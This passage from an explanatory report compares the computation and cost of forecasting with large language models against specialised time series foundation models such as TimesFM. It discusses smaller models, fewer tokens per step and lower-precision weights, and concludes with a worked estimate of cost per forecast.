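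Users of time series foundation models can choose smaller versions too. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to the errors of 21 such models. For a history of 2,048 steps, the formula implies that shrinking a model from 2.5 billion parameters to 4 million raises the error by only about 10%. IBM Research reports that its small TTM-r3 model supports thousands of forecasts per second. So using a smaller language model does not necessarily narrow the gap in computation between it and these specialised models.

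Using fewer tokens per step may be the most attractive change. When Yang used one token per value, errors fell along with the token count, though better scaling may have caused part of the drop in errors. A shorter history can also save tokens, often without harming the forecast.

Storing the parameters in fewer bits mainly reduces memory use and the time spent fetching them. Park and colleagues used four bits for their largest models but did not repeat the tests at higher precision, so their results do not show whether the lower precision made the forecasts worse. It could account for some of the gap between LLaMA-3.1 70B and the linear models.

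With several of these changes combined, a model with 8 billion parameters, two tokens per step and five continuations would need $3.1\times10^{13}$ operations for the worked case, about 2% of the original number but still 2,500 times as many as TimesFM-3. At the 2024 price of Llama 3 8B, 20 cents per million tokens, the forecast would cost about 0.04 cents. Running TimesFM for 51 milliseconds on a processor rented at 2 dollars per hour costs about 0.003 cents. For a few hundred forecasts, neither amount matters, so accuracy is a much better reason to choose between the models.
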